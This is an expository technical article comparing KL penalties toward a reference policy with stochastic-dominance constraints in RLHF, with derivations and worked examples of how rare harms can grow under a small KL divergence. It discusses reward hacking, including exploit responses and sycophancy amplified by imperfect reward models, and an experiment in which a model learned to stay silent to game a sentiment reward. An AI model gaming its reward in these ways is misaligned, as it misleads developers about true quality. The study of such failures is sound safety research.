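# KL regularization toward a reference policy versus outcome dominance over it

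## Two ways to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from

KL regularization and outcome dominance are two requirements that developers can place on an AI model while they train it further. Both compare the new version with an earlier one. KL regularization keeps the new version's choice of responses statistically close to the old version's. "KL" stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, the mathematicians who introduced the underlying measure in 1951. Outcome dominance allows the responses to change but constrains their results. For every possible threshold between acceptable and bad results, the new version must be no more likely than the old one to produce a bad result.

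Developers have the same reason to want KL regularization or outcome dominance. They start with a model whose behavior they know and can mostly tolerate, and they want to make it more useful without making it more dangerous. KL regularization keeps the new model close to the old one, and nobody has to define harm to use it. But it measures closeness in probabilities, and a rare harm can become several times more common while the probabilities barely change.

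### Where the two models come from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability for every action. For example, a thermostat that always turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a policy with two actions. For a chat model, the state is the user's prompt, x, the action is the complete response, y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y.

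Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a policy that continues text fluently but is unreliable as an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and set out what became the standard recipe for the next steps. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these examples until it imitates them.

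Imitation only goes so far. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer to write down. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out (their survey shares its title with Lambert's book). So developers show annotators pairs of model-written responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. From these choices they train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r(x, y). The usual assumption is that the chance of an annotator preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

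P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead gives about a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the odds, and a score of zero has no meaning, such as "harmless", by itself.

During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting policy is the learned policy, written π. In this setup, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. This simplification does not hold for an agent that edits files or browses the web over many steps.

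Training maximizes a score, the trained reward, which is only an estimate of true value, or how good a result is by the standard the designers care about. A policy under enough pressure to raise the score may drift toward responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the trained reward rises while true value falls or stays the same. Liu and colleagues give this danger as the reason for keeping the learned policy close to an earlier model.

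That earlier model is the reference policy, π_ref. In practice it is a frozen copy, whose parameters stay fixed during training. It is usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, though Lambert notes that a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning can also be used. If the reference were updated along with the learned policy, a limit on the gap between them would restrict how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from where it began.

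Training recipes have become much more complicated since 2022, and some omit the KL penalty toward a reference policy. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that the developers of two recent models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, train without one.

### Measuring closeness: KL divergence

For a given prompt x, the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

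where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: draw a response from the learned policy, work out how many times likelier the learned policy makes it than the reference does, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. Developers then average again over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the learned policy makes every response it gives exactly twice as likely as the reference did, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

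Trainers cannot sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the average from samples. They sample a response from the learned policy, compute its log-probability under both the policy and the frozen reference, and subtract the reference's value from the policy's. Since the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and they can do the subtraction token by token.

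Responses that the learned policy makes rarer can contribute negative amounts, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Lambert cautions that KL is not a true distance, though people often call it one. One reason is that it depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose the reference gives two responses probability one half each, and the learned policy drops one of them. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. Developers use the order with the learned policy first. This order heavily penalizes putting substantial probability on responses the reference would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalizes dropping responses the reference did give.

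KL divergence is commonly used in two ways. A KL penalty reduces the training reward by β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the reference. A KL budget caps the divergence at a fixed amount.

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to responses, not on whether those responses are helpful, useless or catastrophic.

### Ranking outcomes: first-order stochastic dominance

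To say that one policy is no worse than another, we need a value for the outcome when each policy acts. Let V be that value, a single number where higher is better. Some researchers use costs instead. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, for example, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train language models with a dominance objective on a harmfulness score. For costs, lower is better, so every inequality below reverses.

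A policy and the situations it meets together determine an outcome distribution, which gives the probability of each value that V can take. Different responses often lead to equally good results, so the outcome distribution contains less information than the policy. The cumulative distribution function, F_π(t), is the probability that the outcome under π has value t or less. The quantile function, Q_π(q), describes the same distribution by giving the lowest value t at which F_π(t) reaches q. If Q_π(0.01) is −5, the worst 1% of outcomes have values of −5 or lower.

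The learned policy has first-order stochastic dominance over the reference policy when

F_π(t) ≤ F_ref(t) for every t.

Weak dominance means that, for every threshold t, the learned policy is no more likely than the reference to end at or below t. Equivalently, Q_π(q) ≥ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1, so the worst 1% mark, the median and the best 1% mark are all at least as high as the reference's. Equality is allowed at every threshold, so a policy with exactly the reference's outcome distribution passes. This is the right reading of "no worse", but it means that passing the test is not evidence of improvement.

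Economists developed the idea of dominance to compare gambles for people whose tastes they did not know. A utility function, u, represents how much someone cares about each level of value. It is non-decreasing if a better outcome never counts for less. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hadar and Russell (1969) with the central result that π dominates π_ref if and only if, for every non-decreasing u, the expected value of u(V) is at least as high under π as under π_ref.

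*Stochastic Dominance*, a chapter of MIT lecture notes from 2010, gives a short proof in both directions. Suppose dominance fails, so that at some threshold t* the learned policy is more likely than the reference to end at or below t*. The utility function that is 1 above t* and 0 everywhere else has an expected value equal to the probability of ending above t*. That probability is lower under the learned policy, so at least one non-decreasing utility function has a higher expected value under the reference. Now suppose dominance holds, and each outcome of the reference policy is replaced with the learned policy's outcome at the same quantile. No replacement lowers the value, and the resulting distribution is exactly that of the learned policy, so every non-decreasing utility function has at least as high an expected value under the learned policy as under the reference.

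Dominance is appealing for safety because designers do not have to decide how much worse a disaster is than an annoyance. A company that cares only about average quality and a regulator that cares only about the worst one case in a million would both accept a policy that dominates the reference, provided they rank individual outcomes in the same order. The average is the special case u(V) = V, so dominance implies an average at least as high, but a higher average does not imply dominance. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1992 result by Brockett and Kahane that no finite set of inequalities between moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) is enough to establish dominance.

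In philosophy, decision theorists also widely accept the principle, according to Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. The paper's explanation is that if one option is at least as likely as another to deliver something good, for any threshold of "good", it seems to do as well in every respect that matters. The paper also shows that the usual definition fails when values do not line up on a single scale. Russell imagines one café that offers both good coffee and a pleasant atmosphere two thirds of the time and neither the rest of the time, and another that always offers at least one of the two, but both only a third of the time. Coffee and atmosphere are not comparable with each other. For each possible outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to deliver something at least as good, so it passes the test. Yet if "neither" is bad enough, the second café is plainly the better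 bet. The test is sound when V is a real number, but someone then has to reduce each outcome to a single number.

Even then, many pairs of policies have no ranking. Suppose the reference produces a result worth 5 in 99% of cases and 0 in the other 1%, while a new policy produces 10 in 98% of cases and 0 in 2%. The new policy nearly doubles the average, from 4.95 to 9.8, but also doubles the chance of the worst result. Its cumulative probability is higher than the reference's at 0 and far lower at 5, so the two curves cross and neither policy dominates. A dominance requirement would therefore reject the new policy, as would people who fear the worst result enough, though most others would switch to it.

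### Two policies that pull the rules apart

A small example is enough to show that neither rule implies the other. Suppose that for some prompt only three responses are possible. Responses A and B are equally good, with value 1, and response C is harmful, with value 0. Compare the reference with two candidate policies, P and Q:

| | Value | Reference | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
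| Response B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Response C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.026 | 4.4 |
| Probability of harm | | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Policy P moves three percentage points of probability from A to C, the harmful response. This makes C four times as likely, but P still gives it only 4% of the time, so it adds 0.04 × log 4 ≈ 0.04 × 1.39 ≈ 0.055 nats to the KL divergence. A becomes slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.030 nats and leaves a total of about 0.026. By this measure, P is almost indistinguishable from the reference. But over a million such prompts, P would produce about 40,000 harmful responses, while the reference would produce about 10,000. P fails the dominance test at threshold 0, where its cumulative probability is 0.04 and the reference's is 0.01.

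Policy Q swaps the probabilities of A and B, so it nearly always gives a response that the reference almost never gave. B becomes 98 times likelier, which adds 0.98 × log 98, or about 4.5 nats, to the KL divergence, and the drop in A's probability subtracts a little under 0.05. Yet Q yields value 1 in 99% of cases and value 0 in 1%, exactly as the reference does, so it passes the dominance test with equality at every threshold. A KL budget of 0.1 nats would admit P and exclude Q, and a dominance requirement would do the opposite.

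In their work on inferring an expert's goals from the expert's behavior, Wu and colleagues make the point that matching two distributions and ranking them are separate requirements. Even the distance between two outcome distributions doesn't show which is better. KL divergence, as developers use it, is still less direct because it compares responses rather than outcomes.

The example of Q does not show that dominance is the better rule, because the judgment of Q depends entirely on the claim that A and B are equally good. If B has a flaw that the measure of value misses, Q has moved nearly all of its probability onto a response that people had little reason to examine, and the measured outcome distribution will not show the flaw. The KL divergence at least shows that something large has changed. Closeness to the reference also offers some protection. At zero divergence the two policies are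 the same and so are their outcomes, which suggests that a small enough divergence must guarantee something.

How much a KL penalty guarantees is a mathematical question. It depends on how the penalty reshapes a policy, how far harm can rise within a given KL limit, and whether the answer holds when a policy acts over many steps. What the penalty has prevented in language model training is an empirical question. Dominance raises other difficulties, including how to train a model to satisfy it and which policies it fails to exclude, most obviously those like Q. Since each rule excludes the policy that the other allows, we can also ask whether a single training run can impose both, and what a designer could then guarantee.

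## How a KL penalty reshapes a policy

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

on each prompt. (The prompt x stays the same throughout, so the formulas below leave it out.) The first term is the average trained reward over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is an average over the same responses, so the two terms merge into a single average of

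r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on this modified reward, taking the KL term from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues.

### The exact optimum

Suppose that a trainer could set the probability of every response freely. The best policy then has a simple formula, and finding it takes only a few lines. Write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β). The modified reward becomes

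−β · log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator gives each response a positive weight, but these weights do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), an identity that also appears in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum if Z is finite.

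Researchers call π* an exponential tilt of the reference. Each response starts from its reference probability, which the tilt multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales. When we compare two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

The exponential of the score gap also appears in the formula for annotators' choices, where it gives the odds that an annotator prefers a to b. At β = 1, the tilt therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of a over b by the annotators' odds. If a scores two points higher than b, annotators prefer it 88% of the time, and the tilt multiplies its odds over b by about 7.4. At β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by about 485 million.

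### What β controls

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats β as the number of reward points subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference. As β grows, π* returns to the reference, and as β shrinks toward zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference can give. Many papers define β as the reciprocal, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.

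The effect of a value such as β = 0.1 depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves π* unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues fixed this scale by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs.

How far the policy moves depends on which outputs get high rewards, as well as on β. The divergence of π* from the reference is E_π*[r]/β − log Z. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) computes this divergence for a toy problem with eight possible outputs. With the same β and the same range of rewards, the divergence is much larger when the high rewards go to outputs that are rare under the reference.

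Developers who want a particular divergence can set a KL budget instead. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that the optimum under a budget is also an exponential tilt, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore approximated a budget by choosing a target divergence and adjusting β by up to 2% at each update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

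### How the penalty applies token by token

Like the divergence itself, the penalty splits into one charge per token:

β · [log π(y_t | earlier tokens) − log π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)]

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to every token. If the learned policy gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, the penalty for that token is β × log 500, or about 6.2β. If the learned policy makes a token less likely than the reference does, the penalty is negative and works as a small bonus.

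The KL penalty is applied per token, but the tilt weights each token by the rewards of the full responses it could lead to, rather than by a score of its own. The probability of the next token under π* is the reference's probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference might finish the response after that token, then rescaled. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with the remaining length, so calculating this average is impractical for a language model, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Developers know the formula for π* but cannot sample from it directly, so they approach it in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

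### What the penalty rules out and what it makes expensive

If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does π*, since zero times any weight is zero. Every other response keeps a positive probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) states both facts and adds that the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is bounded. If all the scores lie within a range of width R, no response can be more than exp(R/β) times as likely under π* as under the reference. With scores between 0 and 2 and β = 1, that limit is about 7.4. Without the penalty there is no such limit, because an optimal policy may put all its probability on a single top-scoring response.

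Language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, so the size of the KL penalty on a string matters more than whether the reference could produce it. Consider a string of 24 tokens, each of which the reference would choose one time in 10,000. A policy that always produced this string would have a KL divergence from the reference of 24 × log 10,000, or about 221 nats. At β = 0.1, the string's reward would have to exceed that of ordinary text by about 22 points before the regularized policy favored it.

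The KL penalty discourages gibberish. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for continuing passages from books in a positive tone, and wrote that optimizing this reward without a constraint would lead to incoherent text. When they used human judges for such tasks, the judges assessed only style, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The penalty protects much less when the overrated text is fluent. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment, and the reference opens this way 1% of the time. Moving entirely to such answers adds only log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, an unearned bonus of half a point is enough to make most answers open with a compliment.

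The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one of two purposes of its KL term, the other being to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single answer. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to address drift from the reward model's training text by collecting new human judgments on the policy's outputs as it changed. This made little difference for the style tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh judgments 71% of the time.

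### Dominance on the trained reward

The formula for π* has a consequence for outcomes that is easy to miss. The ratio

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

depends on the response only through its score, and it rises with the score. It equals 1 when the score is β · log Z. Responses that score below this break-even point become rarer, and responses above it become more common.

For any threshold t below the break-even point, every response scoring t or less has become rarer, so their total probability has fallen. If t is at or above the break-even point, every response scoring more than t has become more common, so the probability of scoring t or less has again fallen. Either way F_π*(t) ≤ F_ref(t), which is first-order stochastic dominance with the trained reward as the measure of value. This holds for every positive β and on every prompt, and therefore on average over any mix of prompts.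 A KL penalty with perfect optimization thus produces a form of outcome dominance without an explicit constraint requiring it.

Best-of-n sampling does the same without any training. It draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest score. The returned response scores t or less only if all n do, which happens with probability F_ref(t)^n. This is no larger than F_ref(t), because F_ref(t) is at most 1. Mroueh states as a proposition that the reward of best-of-n is at least as high as the reference's at every quantile and on average.

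Mroueh also proves that best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. Several earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence, but it is exact only when the scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score. Otherwise it is an upper bound. Doubling n raises the bound by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

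A variant called soft best-of-n connects the two methods. It draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), its distribution approaches the exact tilt as n grows, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Its probability ratio also rises with the score, so the threshold argument applies here too. Phan and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n never moves further from the reference than the tilt with the same β.

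Dominance on the trained reward is worth little by itself, though, because almost any policy has it for some reward. Solving the formula for r gives

r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + a constant.

Direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this inversion. Any policy that can give the same responses as the reference is the exact optimum for the reward on the right-hand side. Policy P from the earlier three-response example, which made the harmful response C four times as common, is therefore the exact optimum for a reward that scores C about 1.4β above the good response A. At β = 0.1, this is an error of 0.14 points. Whether this result matters for safety depends on how the trained reward relates to true value.

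### When dominance carries over to true value

Let V be the true value of a response. Dominance in the trained reward carries over to V if V is stochastically increasing in the reward. This means that, for every level v, the share of responses with V above v among those with reward r never falls as r rises.

To see why this is enough, let g_v(r) be the share of the reference's responses with score r whose value exceeds v. The tilt multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so g_v(r) is also the share under π*. The probability that π* produces a value above v is the average of g_v over the scores that π* obtains. By assumption, g_v never decreases as the score rises, and π*'s score distribution dominates the reference's, so this average is at least as high under π* as under the reference. π* is therefore at least as likely as the reference to exceed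 v, for every v. The same proof works for best-of-n if ties are broken at random.

This condition is demanding because it must hold at every level of value, including that of the rarest catastrophic responses. Such responses must be no more common among top-scoring responses than among those with middling scores, so a reward model can track quality well on average and still fail the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exact test follows from a theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For any behavior that a response either shows or does not, the tilt changes its probability by

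Cov_ref(behavior, exp(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over responses from the reference. If the behavior is "has true value v or less", then π* dominates the reference on true value exactly when this covariance is zero or negative for every v.

Whether training makes a behavior more or less common can depend on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Under a strong penalty, the behavior becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than those without it, and less common if they score lower. Under a weak penalty, a few responses with extreme scores can determine the direction of the change. The same behavior may therefore become rarer under a strong penalty but more common under a weak one.

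Shapira and colleagues used the theorem to study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They took many factual questions in which the user had signaled a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

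### A worked failure

Suppose that a reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2, and that the reference produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A quarter of the responses that score 2 are harmful exploits, with a true value of −1. For all other responses the score is correct. With β = 1, Z is about 2.79 and the tilt gives:

| Response | Trained reward | True value | Reference | Optimum π* | Ratio |
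|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Fair | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.65 |
| Exploit | 2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.65 |

The KL divergence of π* from the reference is about 0.32 nats. π* necessarily dominates the reference on the trained reward. The probability of scoring 0 falls from 50% to 18%, and that of scoring 1 or less falls from 80% to 47%. But the exploits score as well as the good responses, so the tilt multiplies the probability of both by 2.65. The probability of harm therefore rises from 5% to about 13%, and dominance on true value fails at the lowest threshold.

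Meanwhile, the average true value rises from 0.55 to 0.95. A developer who tracked only averages would see the trained reward and the true value both improve at a small KL divergence, and would miss that the worst outcome had become more than twice as common.

A stronger penalty reduces the damage but does not reverse it. At β = 10, exploits rise only to 5.7%, but most of the improvement disappears too. No finite β keeps exploits at 5%, because they score above average. Best-of-n also increases the share of exploits. With n = 4, at least one response scores 2 in 59% of cases, so exploits make up nearly 15% of the output.

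The increase can be far larger when β is small. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which the tilt can be computed exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Before the tilt, it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The reward came from an AI judge instructed to favor agreement with the user. A tilt with a penalty weight equivalent to β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%.

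Shapira and colleagues observe that amplification almost vanishes when the reference almost never shows a behavior. In this result, 3.1% was not rare enough at that strength of tilt. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the model itself did not help much either. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of the draws were correct answers and gave no information about how the judge scored wrong ones.

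Average true value can also get worse. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as optimization against an imperfect reward intensifies: true value can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They compare the rise and then fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many responses tends to be one the reward model overrates. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find that soft best-of-n suffers less from this than ordinary best-of-n, especially when the reward model is poor.

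### Where real training departs from the tilt

Everything above about π* assumes that training reaches it. Shapira et al. and Dandapanthula et al. both acknowledge that this is an idealization. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and the model may not be able to represent π*.

Some training code does not optimize the intended objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common ways of estimating the KL penalty from samples. Subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy. Putting the same log-ratio into the loss, the function that the optimizer differentiates, gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the policy toward the reference. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a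 less noisy estimate into the loss, but its gradient is also biased.

Shah and colleagues then trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each method. The correct version trained stably and gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. GRPO's version was also stable, but putting the simple log-ratio in the loss made training unstable, and putting the less noisy estimate in the reward made it collapse. A developer can therefore report a value of β and a reference policy without having optimized J.

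A second departure is that the same network answers every prompt. An update that makes a phrase more likely on one prompt also makes it more likely on others, regardless of how the phrase scores there. The ratio π/π_ref then no longer depends on the score alone, so both steps of the argument can fail. Dominance on the trained reward may fail on some prompts, and where it holds, the mix of good and bad responses at a given score may still change.

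If the exploits in the worked example all use one easily learned trick, while good answers require a different effort each time, training might reach the same distribution of scores as π* but with every response that scores 2 being an exploit. This policy would still dominate the reference on the trained reward, but it would cause harm 53% of the time. Its KL divergence would be about 1.06 nats, compared with 0.32 for π*, so the penalty favors π*, but an imperfect optimizer may still end up at the harmful policy.

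The tilted policy is guaranteed to dominate the reference only on the score that training maximized. Developers often care about other results of the same response, such as its cost, its length, whether it reveals private information or what the user does next. Training on a helpfulness reward doesn't guarantee dominance on any of these unless they improve with the score. The covariance formula gives the direction in which each one changes, but a developer has to measure that result to use the formula.

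## What a KL limit promises about outcomes

Suppose we know only that a fine-tuned model satisfies KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ d, measured over whole responses. We don't know what reward it was trained on, which algorithm was used or how close training came to the optimum. Any conclusion we draw about outcomes must then hold even for the worst policy within the limit.

### From responses to outcomes

By the data-processing inequality, if the responses of two policies go through the same process, the outcomes cannot be further apart in KL divergence than the responses were. The process might be a user acting on advice, a computer running code or a judge grading an answer.

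To see why, sort the responses by the outcome they lead to. The probability of a response is the probability of its outcome times the probability of that response given the outcome. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL between the outcome distributions + average KL within each outcome.

The last term is an average of divergences and cannot be negative, so the KL between the outcome distributions is at most d. If chance also affects the outcome, the same argument works for pairs of response and outcome, as long as each response has the same outcome probabilities under both policies. Policy Q from the earlier example, which swapped two equally good responses, is an extreme case because all of its 4.4 nats come from differences between responses with the same outcome.

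Now take a single bad event that has probability p₀ under the reference and p under the learned policy. Only two outcomes matter, so the inequality becomes

kl(p‖p₀) = p · log(p/p₀) + (1−p) · log[(1−p)/(1−p₀)] ≤ d.

No better bound is possible from d and p₀ alone. Suppose a policy multiplies the reference probability of every response leading to the event by p/p₀, and of every other response by (1−p)/(1−p₀). The event then has probability p, and the policy's divergence from the reference is exactly kl(p‖p₀).

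### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose that the reference causes some disaster once in a million responses. Solving kl(p‖p₀) = d for p gives the highest rate that each KL limit allows:

| KL limit d (nats) | Largest possible p | Increase over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | about 1,600 times |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | about 12,000 times |
| 1 | 9.5% | about 95,000 times |
| 10 | 76% | about 760,000 times |

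Substituting p = 0.095 into the formula checks the third row. The first term is 0.095 × log 95,000 ≈ 0.095 × 11.46 ≈ 1.089, and the second is 0.905 × log 0.905 ≈ −0.090. The total is 0.999 nats, just inside the limit.

These rates are high because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the increase by p. Making the disaster 95,000 times more likely adds 11.5 nats for each response that causes it, but fewer than a tenth of all responses do. For the same reason, a limit of 1 nat would still allow a rate of 5.9% if the reference caused the disaster once in a billion responses instead of once in a million.

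An event that is impossible under the reference stays impossible at any finite KL divergence. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two policies assign to any event. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let such an event happen 1% of the time. They also say that a KL limit keeps unlikely disasters very unlikely, but the table supports this only for small d.

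The limit d covers the whole response, so a small divergence per token can add up to a large total. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of 5 nats, which is enough to allow the one-in-a-million disaster 41% of the time. If d is an average over prompts, the bound applies to the event's overall rate, and the rate on a single prompt can be far higher. For example, a policy that diverges by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand, and not at all on the rest, has an average divergence of 0.01 nats.

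A modest increase in more common harms also requires very little divergence. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 Instruct gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On one benchmark, the rate was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the final model, after direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. They did not report the KL divergence between the two versions, but the smallest divergence that allows this increase is kl(0.098‖0.048), or about 0.02 nats. Only a limit tighter than that on those prompts would have ruled out the increase.

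### When the reference is itself an imitation

The bound also depends on p₀, which is the reference model's probability, not that of the people it learned from. If a person would never take a certain action, a model trained to imitate them will usually still give it some small probability, because its training data cannot rule out everything. Cohen and colleagues show that a fine-tuned policy and the person can both be arbitrarily close to the imitation, even though the fine-tuned policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

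Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, there is a policy that gets nearly maximal reward with a bounded KL divergence from the imitator. The bound depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward and the event, and it does not grow with the length of the task. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real language model is such an imitator.

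They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They enforced a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, in the switch to silence. Once a transcript contained several empty turns, the reference model also assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added little divergence.

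At 10 nats the teacher was silent less consistently. But if the reference imitated real conversations perfectly, a 10-nat budget could make a behavior certain only if at least one conversation in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, already contained it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget fixed, silence was no less frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

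The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. It would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it, and would use the remaining probability to ask for help. With high probability, a KL limit toward this reference is at least as strict as one toward the person's own policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference at the scale of a language model.

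### Common events and average losses

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound, which holds for every event at once:

|p − p₀| ≤ √(d/2).

At d = 0.01 this bound allows a change of 7 percentage points, and at d = 0.1 a change of 22 points. It is almost exact at small d for an event with probability one half under the reference policy. For the one-in-a-million disaster it is very loose: at d = 0.01 it allows a probability of 7%, while the exact maximum is 0.16%. Above d = 2 it allows a change of more than 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

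Since "the outcome has value t or less" is an event, Pinsker's inequality also gives an approximate form of outcome dominance:

F_π(t) ≤ F_ref(t) + √(d/2) for every t.

A developer who can tolerate a few percentage points of deterioration at any threshold could rely on this bound, but it doesn't help with harms that must stay far below 1%. If a loss always lies between 0 and B, the same inequality limits the increase in average loss to B · √(d/2).

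Many losses have no natural maximum. For these, Mroueh uses a bound that depends on how quickly large values become rare. A loss L is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference if

log E_ref[exp(λ(L − E_ref[L]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

Roughly, this means that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average loss can then change by at most

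|E_π[L] − E_ref[L]| ≤ σ√(2d).

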